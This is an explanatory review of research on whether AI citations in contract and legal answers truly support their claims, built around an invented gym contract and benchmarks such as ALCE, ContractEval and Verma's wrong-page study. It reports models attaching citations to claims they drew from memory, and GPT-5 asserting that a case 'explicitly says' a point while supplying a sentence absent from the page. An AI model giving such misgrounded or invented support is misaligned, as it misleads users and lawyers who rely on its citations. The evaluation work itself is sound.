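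This suggests, but does not prove, that citing and answering can be partly separate processes. van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model reached its answers, and they studied only one model, which is tiny compared with current commercial ones. The behavior of stronger models is somewhat reassuring. GPT-6-astra almost always followed Wu and Xiao's altered definitions, which it could only do by using the supplied text. Anyone can run a similar test on a contract assistant by changing 30 days to 60 in the contract and asking the same question again.

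*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) automates a related test. The software asks the same model the same question again, gives it only the cited sentences, and accepts the citation if the answer stays the same. On a public collection of commercial contracts, the sentences three older models cited as their sources passed between 55% and 71% of the time. The paper's own method finds a set of sentences that reproduces the answer, then removes any that are not needed to reproduce it, so its citations always pass.

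Passing shows that the cited text is enough for that model to give that answer, which is more than a verbatim check shows. It does not show that the answer is right, and the pruning can remove clauses that a complete answer needs. If the assistant has told the gym member only that they can cancel at any time, the model can reproduce that answer from clause 7.1 alone, so the software will discard clause 7.4 as unnecessary.

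### What software can guarantee

If the contract is stored where the model cannot alter it, ordinary software can guarantee that the cited words exist and that the display reproduces them exactly. It can also guarantee that every sentence has a link, by deleting those that lack one. These guarantees hold however weak the model is, but they cover only the text that the software extracted from the version it processed. If the gym later adds a sentence near the start of its terms, every character position after it shifts, so a record of the citation has to include a copy of the version cited.

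*LegalHalluLens* distinguishes sums and dates, which a program can compare directly with the source, from obligations, where an exception or time limit may matter as much as the main verb. A program can confirm that the £40 in an answer matches the order form. But it could just as easily confirm a minimum term of 12 months against clause 1.4, even though the order form sets 24 months and takes precedence.

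Only a person or a model that reads the whole contract would catch that mistake, so completeness is a matter of judgement. Whether a clause supports a statement is also a matter of judgement. A developer can have a second model judge support, as Guan does, but its verdict is an estimate and can be wrong. An exact quotation is weak evidence that the second model will find the statement supported. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable by Construction* that, on clinical questions, Claude Opus 5 gave verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims but fully substantiated 37.1%.

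## How often does a cited passage support the claim attached to it?

In recent tests of the more capable models, the cited text fully supported between a third and nearly four-fifths of claims. The figure varies with the model, its instructions, how much it has to search and who judges the result. The tests don't measure whether an answer is complete, so a misleading answer can still get full marks, as the gym assistant's does.

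### What counts as support

Most current tests derive from a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the cited text. The gym assistant's answer passes easily because, according to clause 7.1, a member can cancel at any time on 30 days' notice.

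The statement has to make sense by itself before anyone can apply the test. One of their examples is "He was 25 years old", which a reader cannot check without knowing that "he" is George Harrison and that the sentence refers to when his first solo album came out. A contract assistant's "Yes, you can leave then" also needs the contract and the date filled in.

The reader may also use a little reasoning to get from the passage to the claim. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the claim that he was 25, even though it doesn't state his age. Likewise, an order form that lists a monthly fee of £40 supports the claim that a year's membership costs £480.

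Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source to other measures. By their standard, an out-of-date copy of the gym's terms supports a claim just as well as the current one.

### Recall, precision and the gym assistant's answer

Human checking is slow and expensive, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated it. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions from three collections. A model answers each one from retrieved passages of about 100 words and cites the passages it relies on. A second model then judges whether the cited passages establish each sentence of the answer. ALCE turns these judgements into two scores, and *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines them into one with the harmonic mean:

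```
recall    = statements that their citations fully support / all statements
precision = citations that count / all citations
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Let φ(text, s) be 1 if the text alone establishes statement s, and 0 if it does not. A statement s with citations C scores 1 for recall when φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c counts towards precision if its statement scores 1 for recall and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant when φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, meaning that c does not establish the statement alone and the other citations establish it without c. F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is low if either score is low. For example, a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2 give an F1 of 0.33.

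The table applies these formulas to the gym assistant's answer and to a more helpful one, with two different sets of citations.

| Answer | Citations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can cancel at any time on 30 days' notice." | Clause 7.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "You can cancel on 30 days' notice, but if you leave before the end of your 24-month minimum term you must pay the monthly fee for each remaining month." | Clauses 7.1 and 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
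| The same helpful answer | Clauses 7.1, 7.4 and 14.2, and the order form | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The misleading answer scores higher than the helpful one. The helpful answer scores zero when it cites only clauses 7.1 and 7.4, because neither contains the figure of 24 months and a sentence fails if the cited passages leave out any of its details. (The F1 formula then divides zero by zero, which testers usually count as zero.) Adding the order form and clause 14.2 raises recall but lowers precision. A careful lawyer would cite clause 14.2, because it makes the order form prevail over the 12 months in clause 1.4. Under the formula, though, it counts as irrelevant because the other three passages already support the sentence.

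Gao and colleagues designed ALCE to score fluency and correctness as well as citations, because a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying out the top retrieved passage and citing it. But scoring correctness requires a reference answer, and a gym member's question about their contract has one only if someone who knows the contract has written it.

Early results were poor. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, ChatGPT's recall was 51.1% and GPT-4's was at best 48.5%. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) used human raters to assess search engines with built-in chatbots. Bing Chat had a recall of 58.7% and a precision of 89.5%, so most of its citations were sound, but many of its statements lacked sufficient citations.

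Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) later criticized scores like ALCE's in *CiteEval* for ignoring passages that the system retrieved but did not cite. They had people read all the retrieved passages for 1,200 answers before rating the citations from 1 to 5. An ALCE-style recall score had a correlation of only 0.41 with the ratings of individual statements (1 is a perfect correlation). Their own automatic judge, which also uses the uncited passages, reached 0.73.

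A judge with that wider view could compare clause 7.1 with clause 7.4 if the search had found both. But the raters were looking for missing evidence and more credible sources, not for exceptions that change the answer. A judge of contract advice would need instructions to look for such exceptions.

### Exact quotations with incomplete support

The most detailed recent test is about medicine, not contracts. Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models 222 questions about four American clinical guidelines, on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections of the guidelines: a plain lookup, a patient's case, and a question about how to discuss the advice with a patient. Every model received the same retrieved sections, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. The models had to answer in two or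 three short sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to each claim.

The claims then went through a series of checks. Does the claim have a citation? Does at least one of its quotations appear in the guideline word for word, allowing for formatting and omission marks? Do the quotations, read alone, support every point in the claim? Software did the first two checks and a DeepSeek model did the last. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all the claims each one made:

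| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |

The high scores for having a citation mean little by themselves. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examined claims that small open models had made from memory instead of from the passages supplied. Four of the models still attached citations to 89–100% of these claims, about as often as when they had used the passages. There were only 35 to 70 such claims per model, but the presence of a citation was clearly not a reliable sign that a model had used the passages.

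Most of the losses in the clinical test come at the last step, and in nearly all of them the quotation supports only part of the claim. Of the 645 claims for which Opus 5 gave a verbatim quotation, the quotation fully supported 244, partly supported 399, and did not support two. In one case, Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12-week starting point.

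The same thing could easily happen with the gym contract. Suppose the assistant says that a member can cancel on 30 days' notice "by emailing the front desk", and quotes clause 7.1. The quotation is exact and supports most of the sentence, but it doesn't mention email. A member who sees that the notice period is right may well trust the rest, and then find that another clause requires a letter.

Unsupported details of this kind accounted for 347 of the shortfalls in Opus 5's answers. In another 40, the model made a recommendation stronger than the quoted text, for instance by changing "should" to "must", which would matter at least as much in a contract.

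Longer sentences explain some of the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, because they contain more details to support and Opus 5 writes more of them. But among claims of under 25 words, Opus 5's quotations still gave full support only 59.3% of the time, against 81.0% for GPT-5.4. (These percentages cover only claims with a verbatim quotation.)

The instructions also made a difference. The original prompt called for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supported every point in the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, while the quotations became about a quarter longer on average. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that very short citations often leave out something needed to support the claim.

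Most of the missing evidence was in text the models had already read. The researchers gave the DeepSeek model the guideline sections and each claim that contained an unsupported detail, and asked it to copy out words that supported that detail. It found a verbatim passage for 316 of Opus 5's 345 such claims. Counting these as fully supported raises Opus 5's share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the software confirmed only that the new passages were verbatim, and nobody judged again whether they completed the support.

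Opus 5 was therefore mostly quoting too little rather than making things up. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem on the web, where some chatbot claims were supported by pages the chatbot had retrieved but never cited. A developer can fix much of this by adding a second search for supporting words, but that search would not add clause 7.4 to an answer that leaves out the charge.

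These results are relevant to contracts because clinical guidelines are also long documents in numbered sections, full of rules that apply only to certain people in certain circumstances, and the models had to support their answers with quotations from them. Contracts are probably harder, since each clinical question came from a single subsection, whereas the gym member's answer depends on several clauses and an order form. Zhang and colleagues describe their set-up as close to the best case for the models. The exact percentages will not carry over to contracts, but the gap between how often quotations are word-for-word accurate and how often they fully support the claim probably will.

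The percentages also vary between runs. Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in the two repeat runs, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%, so the first run was the lowest for both. The study dates from September 2026 and does not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models or other newer releases. No comparable tests of those models have turned up so far. They may do better, but being stronger overall does not guarantee it, since GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 in all three runs.

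### Citations to web pages

Many assistants search the web and cite whole pages, which gives the reader much more to check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models research 130 questions online and write reports with links. Software then checked whether each link worked, whether the cited page was about the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

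For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases.

The models rank quite differently here than in the clinical test. GPT-5 mini, the best model on the clinical guidelines, came last of the eleven, with 38.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5, third from the bottom on the guidelines, came second with 68.9%. Both rankings could be right, because the two tests differ in almost everything, including what counts as a success. But a firm choosing a model for contract work can't rely on a score from another task.

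Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from two to 150, factual support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. The share of pages on the right subject never fell below 92%. They attribute the drop in factual support to models mixing up which fact came from which source when they have many sources.

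This drop may not much affect an assistant that explains one lease, because it needs few searches. It should concern a company that wants answers from thousands of its own agreements more, although the experiment used only public web pages and the same drop might not occur with contracts.

Some details of the method may have made the scores too low. For the subject test, the researchers cut each page to its first 5,000 characters. They do not mention a cut for the factual test, but their outline of the program passes the same fetched page to both tests, so it is unclear whether the factual judge had the full text. If it did not, it would have failed claims supported only by later text. In the earlier example, clause 7.1 began at character 5210 of the gym's terms, so a judge with the shortened copy would have rejected a valid citation to it.

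The program also compares each claim with one page at a time, so a claim that needs two pages fails against both. Shortened pages would not easily explain the drop with more searching, since pages would have been shortened regardless of the amount of searching. Claims that combine several pages might explain part of the drop, because they probably become more common as the number of sources grows.

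Other figures for web citations vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites results from Kevin Wu and colleagues, who tested seven models on medical questions in 2025. Between 50% and 90% of the answers lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the individual statements had no support.

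An answer is fully supported only if every claim in it is supported. If each claim had a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, fewer than half of answers with seven claims would be fully supported. A supplier of contract software who advertises a support rate should therefore say whether it measures the share of claims or the share of answers.

### How far to trust the judges

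Almost all the recent figures come from one model judging another. Zhang and colleagues checked their DeepSeek judge against two of the paper's own authors, who each labelled 70 claims without knowing its verdicts. It agreed with them 91% and 89% of the time, which is good agreement on a small sample. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek with Grok 4.3, the rate of full support fell for every model, by up to 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4 stayed far ahead of Opus 5, so the comparison between those two is much more reliable than either percentage.

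Earlier judges were considerably less accurate. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven collections of human-labelled claims, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 for the task, and it scored about 80%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. On questions written by experts in their own fields, GPT-4 wrongly accepted unsupported claims about four times as often as it wrongly rejected supported ones, at least when it answered without first writing out its reasoning.

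They examined more than 300 errors made by GPT-3.5 and attributed about two-thirds to missed details, such as a number or an event. Another 26.8% arose because the human labellers had seen the whole web page while the model had only an extract. Today's models are much better at details, but a stronger model given only an extract would still have read less than the labellers.

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein tested whether an automatic scorer that works on one collection also works on others in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (June 2026). They compared eight scorers that are cheaper to run than a large language model, measuring the probability that each ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one. Random guessing would give 0.5. One scorer reached 0.90 on short factual answers but 0.53 on long explanations. None of the eight stayed close to the best on all four main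 collections, and picking the scorer with the best average on three of them was a poor way to choose one for the fourth.

Claude Opus 4.8, a large model that was simply instructed to judge support, scored more consistently, between 0.73 and 0.92 on the same collections. It cost roughly 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the claims.

A second large model's opinion is a limited check because two models can make the same mistake. On 160 claims, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 had an agreement of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels may explain some of the gap, since the claims came from *AttributionBench*, where the people had sometimes seen more text than the models. Ding and colleagues recommend testing any judge on human-labelled examples of the kind it will handle. For a contract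 assistant, this means paying lawyers to label a sample of real answers.

AI judges may be more dependable for flagging serious errors than for scoring answers. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) studied long answers to questions about cryptocurrency and found that its AI judge reliably identified critical failures but did not reproduce human annotators' scores. A contract assistant could use a judge to hold back a doubtful claim until a person has read the clause.

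## How well do AI tools find and check passages in contracts and case law?

A support score covers only the text that a model cites. Tests on contracts can also count what the model missed, because lawyers have marked the relevant words in advance. In these tests, models find common clauses fairly well but hardly ever find some of the rarer ones. In case law tests, models almost always detect a citation to an unrelated case, but they often accept a citation to the wrong page of the right case. That mistake is a particular risk for contract assistants, because all their citations point to the same few documents.

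### The two main contract collections

Most of the contract tests build on two collections from 2021. One of them, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), contains 510 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *Thomson* (2026), which uses it to evaluate language models. Each of its 41 categories of clause has its own question, such as what the renewal term is. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training, working under experienced lawyers, marked the exact words that answer each question, or marked nothing if the contract had no answer.

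Separate questions suit a company checking a seller's contracts before a takeover better than they suit a gym member. One CUAD question is whether a party can end the contract without cause, and the gym's clause 7.1 would answer it. The charge in clause 7.4 would probably come under a different question, about damages fixed in advance and termination fees. A model could therefore get full marks on the cancellation question by returning only clause 7.1.

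In the other collection, ContractNLI, a system must decide whether a contract establishes a given statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and identify the passages that serve as evidence (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, *A Few Good Clauses*, 2026). The labelling instructions in *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning by language models, show how strict this judgement can be. A clause that lets a company disclose confidential information to its affiliates does not establish that the company "may disclose confidential information", because the statement leaves out the restriction to affiliates. The gym assistant's answer would still pass under these instructions, as it does under the general standard for support.

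### Finding the clause

*ContractEval* tested 19 models on CUAD's questions, using 102 contracts of up to 301,000 characters. The test had 4,128 contract-question pairs. In about 70% of them, the contract contains nothing relevant, so the correct answer is "no related clause".

One of its measures is how often a model gives that reply when a relevant clause exists. This is a serious error for a contract assistant, and a citation requirement would not expose it, because an assistant that reports no clause has nothing to cite. The rates ranged from zero to 30.6%. The table shows some of them beside the F1 score, which here combines how many of the marked clauses a model returned in full with how rarely it returned text when there was nothing to find. The last row applies the scoring rules to an imaginary program that answers every question with the entire contract.

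| Model | Wrongly returned "no related clause" | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2% | 0.644 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 0.530 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 0.523 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 0.497 |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 30.6% | 0.475 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 0.188 |
| Imaginary program | 0.0% | 0.46 |

A model can get a perfect result on the first measure by always returning some text. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has a perfect result, which *ContractEval* calls impressive, but its other scores imply that it returned text for about 85% of the questions that had no relevant clause. Where a clause existed, the text it returned covered the marked words only about 31% of the time.

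The imaginary program does surprisingly well because *ContractEval* counts an answer as correct if it covers all the marked words, however much else it contains. A separate measure of word overlap would reveal the extra text. Conversely, a model that always answers "no" will be right most of the time if most of the correct answers are "no". *Thomson* guards against this in its own version of the CUAD questions by scoring the "yes" and "no" answers separately and averaging the two scores.

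Results also depended heavily on the type of clause. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. Subscribers often need the renewal notice clause. These models date from mid-2025 and current ones would probably do better, but a single average score would still hide this kind of gap.

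### Contracts with planted flaws

A model may find a clause but fail to detect that it conflicts with another one. To test this, *Better Call CLAUSE* used a Gemini model to insert flaws into contracts from both collections, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The flaws were vague wording, missing information, misused terminology, broken structure and direct contradictions. Each type came in two forms, one that conflicted with another part of the contract and one that conflicted with the law.

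The simplest task was to answer yes or no when asked whether a document contained a discrepancy. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 90% to 96% of the altered documents, depending on the type of flaw. Judging from its other scores, it also answered yes for about 95% of the unaltered ones, so its answers were almost no help in telling the two apart. The other three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3) answered yes less often, but none of the four was right more than 56% of the time in any category.

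The models then had to point to the flaws and explain them. The passages they picked scored between 61 and 75 out of 100 for word overlap with the altered text, so they were often in roughly the right place. AI judges gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 for completeness. When the flaw was a conflict with the law, the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. This gives little reason to expect a general model to notice when mandatory law overrides a consumer contract.

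All four models were cheap or already old when the test came out in 2025, so the results are a weak guide to what the best models can do now. The flaws are also artificial. Three language-processing researchers checked a quarter of them and accepted nearly all of those, but the only legal expert involved confirmed the categories, not the individual flaws.

### Newer tests on contracts

Lincoln and colleagues at Onit tested their company's own contract model and five general models on 24 complete contracts. They asked each model for 26 pieces of information per contract, such as the payment term and the limits on liability, and required it to quote the text supporting every answer verbatim. Onit's model had the highest F1 score, 0.842, compared with 0.820 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.817 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.779 for GPT-5.4. Such a small lead means little with only 24 contracts and no margins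 of error.

These scores are well above the best in *ContractEval*, probably partly because the models are newer. The test was also easier in two ways. Onit chose its contracts from those in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 items, so the models rarely had to report that something was absent. And for long clauses, such as those on termination or indemnity, an answer counted as correct if its quotation overlapped with the text the lawyers had marked, so a model could leave out the sentence containing an exception and still be marked correct.

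*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) reports a much harder test, in which models reviewed contracts and their reviews were graded against checklists built from the Japan Patent Office's model contracts. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of this autumn, covered 47.5% of the checklist points, although it scored 173 and 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice section of two recent Japanese bar exams. The open models covered 17% to 24% of the checklist points.

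The most likely explanation for this contrast is that an exam question directs the model to the issue, whereas in a contract review the model has to notice it unprompted. A consumer who asks "can I leave?" is in much the same position as Shin's reviewer, since the question gives no hint that a charge exists. The results call for some caution because grading by checklist ignores any sound points a review makes that are not on the list.

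None of these tests specifically scores whether a tool finds every clause that bears on one question. Wu and Xiao's experiments with definitions come closest, but they cover only one kind of link between clauses.

### The right case but the wrong page

Checking a citation ought to be easier than finding one, because the checker already knows where to look. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs. Some stayed as they were, and Verma altered others in one of three ways:

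- replacing the case with one from an unrelated document;
- replacing it with another case cited nearby in the same opinion;
- keeping the case but changing the page number.

The model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page. It then had to decide whether the source supported the statement.

Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 74% to 93% of the nearby ones, which Verma could test only on court opinions. When only the page had changed, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma guesses that briefs may make narrower statements, so that a wrong page stands out more. The percentages for briefs are less certain because they are based on at most 145 citations with page numbers, compared with 1,074 for opinions.

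Some models caught more errors simply because they rejected more citations of every kind. The table gives results for court opinions, first with the original instructions and then with stricter ones that told the model to check for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it covered the right subject.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | Wrong pages caught, stricter instructions | Valid citations rejected, stricter instructions |
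|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Suppose a lawyer has 100 citations to check and ten give the wrong page. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would catch six of the ten but would also reject about 31 of the 90 correct ones. Opus 4.6 would catch about four of the wrong ones and reject about four of the correct ones. Neither is obviously better. A lawyer who has to recheck 31 correct citations may soon start ignoring the warnings, but with Opus 4.6 the lawyer would file about six wrong citations that the checker had approved.

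The stricter instructions made every model catch more wrong pages but also reject more valid citations. With extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 48.5%, and rejected slightly fewer valid citations.

### Why models accept the wrong page

Verma read GPT-5's mistakes. In one, a court had cited page 364 of a case about a Trump casino for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, wrote that the case "explicitly says" something very similar, and supplied a sentence that does not appear on page 371.

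About two-thirds of the missed errors came with an explanation like this, in which GPT-5 wrote that the page stated the point when it did not. Two pages of one decision usually concern the same dispute and often the same legal rule, and GPT-5 treated a page on the same subject as support for the point. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have had little reason to doubt it.

A verbatim text search would have caught many of these mistakes without AI. When the paragraph contained a quotation and GPT-5 failed to notice that the cited page was wrong, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. Checking tools should therefore run a text search first and use a model only for what the search cannot settle.

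Shared subject matter is an even worse guide to whether a passage supports a claim in a contract than in a court opinion. Nearly every clause in the gym's terms is about membership, payment or leaving, so a checker that matches by subject would accept clause 7.4 as the source for the notice period. But a clause is much shorter than a page of a judgment, which should make the comparison easier. Verma did not test contracts, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

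The catch rates may also be a little too low. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of the citations without seeing the expected answers, and they agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the "wrong" pages may therefore have supported the statement by chance. The models tested are also older than the strongest ones now on sale.

*Who Checks the Citations?* found the same weakness using a different method. It planted errors in extracts from appeal briefs and let models search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Some of that gap comes from missing data, since about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A contract assistant should not have this problem, because the clause numbers are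 in the document.

The same study included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American decisions, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, apparently treating absence from the database as proof of invention. GPT-5 checked other sources first and flagged 25%. An assistant working from an incomplete file could make a similar mistake. For example, if it had the gym's standard terms but not the order form, it could reject a correct reference to the 24-month term.

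Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Opus 4.8, and 76.1% of the errors it reported were real, compared with 40.8% for GPT-5. But it found only 62.8% of the planted errors, while GPT-5 found 84.4%.

### Commercial research products

In the best-known test of products that lawyers pay for, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues found that 2024 versions of legal research tools built on retrieval-augmented generation hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library reports. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, and vendors had marketed some of the tools as free of hallucinations.

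Besides invented cases, their count includes answers that get the law wrong and answers that are "misgrounded", meaning they misrepresent a real source by citing it for a claim it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) also uses this term. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often give misgrounded answers. In the defender's example, an assistant asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might describe a split among the courts and cite a case that does not say so.

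Today's products run on much newer models, so the 17% to 33% range should not be quoted as their error rate. More recent evidence is not very reassuring, though. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the multi-state survey tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, while always answering yes would have been right about half the time.

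Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws it should have found, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis's tool found only 29% of the laws, though a smaller share of its yes answers, 31%, were wrong. It also gave different answers to half of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

Many of Westlaw's errors were misgrounded, meaning that the sources it cited did not support its answer. For example, the tool said that Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. It cited real provisions on recovering food stamps and on child support, but none of them allows the deduction. Verma's models made a similar mistake when they accepted a page because it was on the right subject.

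The comparison was somewhat unfair to Westlaw, whose tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. The official survey that supplied the correct answers also had gaps. Afane and colleagues checked 47 of Westlaw's apparent false positives and found that five were right. If the same share held for all its apparent false positives, Westlaw's accuracy would rise by about four percentage points.

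The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%, and 92% after they corrected the official answers. Before a model judges a provision, STARA attaches the related definitions, cross-references and parent provisions. The study does not measure this step's contribution separately, but contract software could easily copy it. In the gym's terms, this step would attach the definition of "Minimum Term" to clause 7.4, but it would not connect clause 7.1 to clause 7.4, because clause 7.1 contains no defined term or cross-reference to follow.

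Independent tests of complete products are rare, partly because vendors can decline to take part. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published its first legal study in February 2025. The study is more relevant to contracts than tests of legal research are, because its tasks included extracting data from documents, answering questions about them and redlining (marking changes to a draft). According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), the study covered products from Thomson Reuters, vLex, Harvey and Vecflow, but Lexis+ AI withdrew from the sections that Vals published.

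Vals followed this in October 2025 by testing Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions of American legal research, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that all four outscored a group of lawyers working without AI and finished within four points of one another. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex pulled out before publication. The results are good evidence that AI research tools can compete with lawyers, but they leave out the products that most lawyers use. The published scores may also make AI research tools as a whole look better than they are, because companies can withdraw after seeing their results.

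Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that public benchmarks measure the wrong thing, because legal work rarely consists of finding one answer. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the criticism is fair for the contract tests, most of which involve finding one clause at a time.

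## How can an accurate quotation mislead?

A quotation can match a contract word for word and still mislead the reader about what they owe. A gym member, for example, could misjudge the amount by hundreds of pounds. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public statements, measures how misleading a message is by comparing the interpretation it encourages with the one that the evidence and context justify, so a message can count as misleading even if every statement in it is true.

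### Three answers from one contract

As before, the member gives notice at the end of month 8. If 30 days count as a month, the membership ends after month 9, and the member pays the usual £40 for that month. The assistant's answer about any further charge depends on which parts of the contract it uses.

| Parts of the contract used | Minimum term | Months left after month 9 | Further charge |
|---|---|---|---|
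| Clause 7.1 | None mentioned | None mentioned | £0 |
| Clauses 7.1, 7.4 and 1.4 | 12 months | 3 | £120 |
| Clauses 7.1, 7.4 and 14.2, and the order form | 24 months | 15 | £600 |

An assistant could attach exact quotations to each of these answers, and they would all pass a verbatim check. The £120 answer is probably the most likely to fool a careful reader, because it warns about the charge, cites three clauses and gets the arithmetic right, and nothing in it suggests that another document sets the minimum term.

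Real gym contracts are split up in the same way. *Terms of Service UK June 2026* (2026) sets out standard terms for gyms whose memberships the company Ashbourne administers. The terms require the member to pay for the "Minimum Membership Period" chosen on the club's joining page, so an assistant that has only the terms cannot tell how long the period is. Leaving the figure out is safer in one respect than including a definite figure that is wrong for this member, as clause 1.4 of the invented contract does.

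### Could the gym collect the £600?

Probably not, and the best evidence comes from older versions of Ashbourne's own contracts. In 2011 the High Court ruled on 13 standard contracts that Ashbourne had recommended to gyms. The Office of Fair Trading's *Ashbourne Management Services*, a summary by the regulator that brought the case, says that ten of the contracts made members who left early pay in full for the rest of the minimum period, as clause 7.4 does. The judge found those terms unfair because the minimum period was a "trap" for people who overestimate how much they will use a gym, and because the terms let Ashbourne demand too much.

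In the other three contracts he accepted a 12-month minimum, because members had more ways to suspend or end their membership. He indicated that a longer minimum would be unfair unless the member could leave on 30 days' notice for a modest sum. Fifteen months' fees would probably not count as modest.

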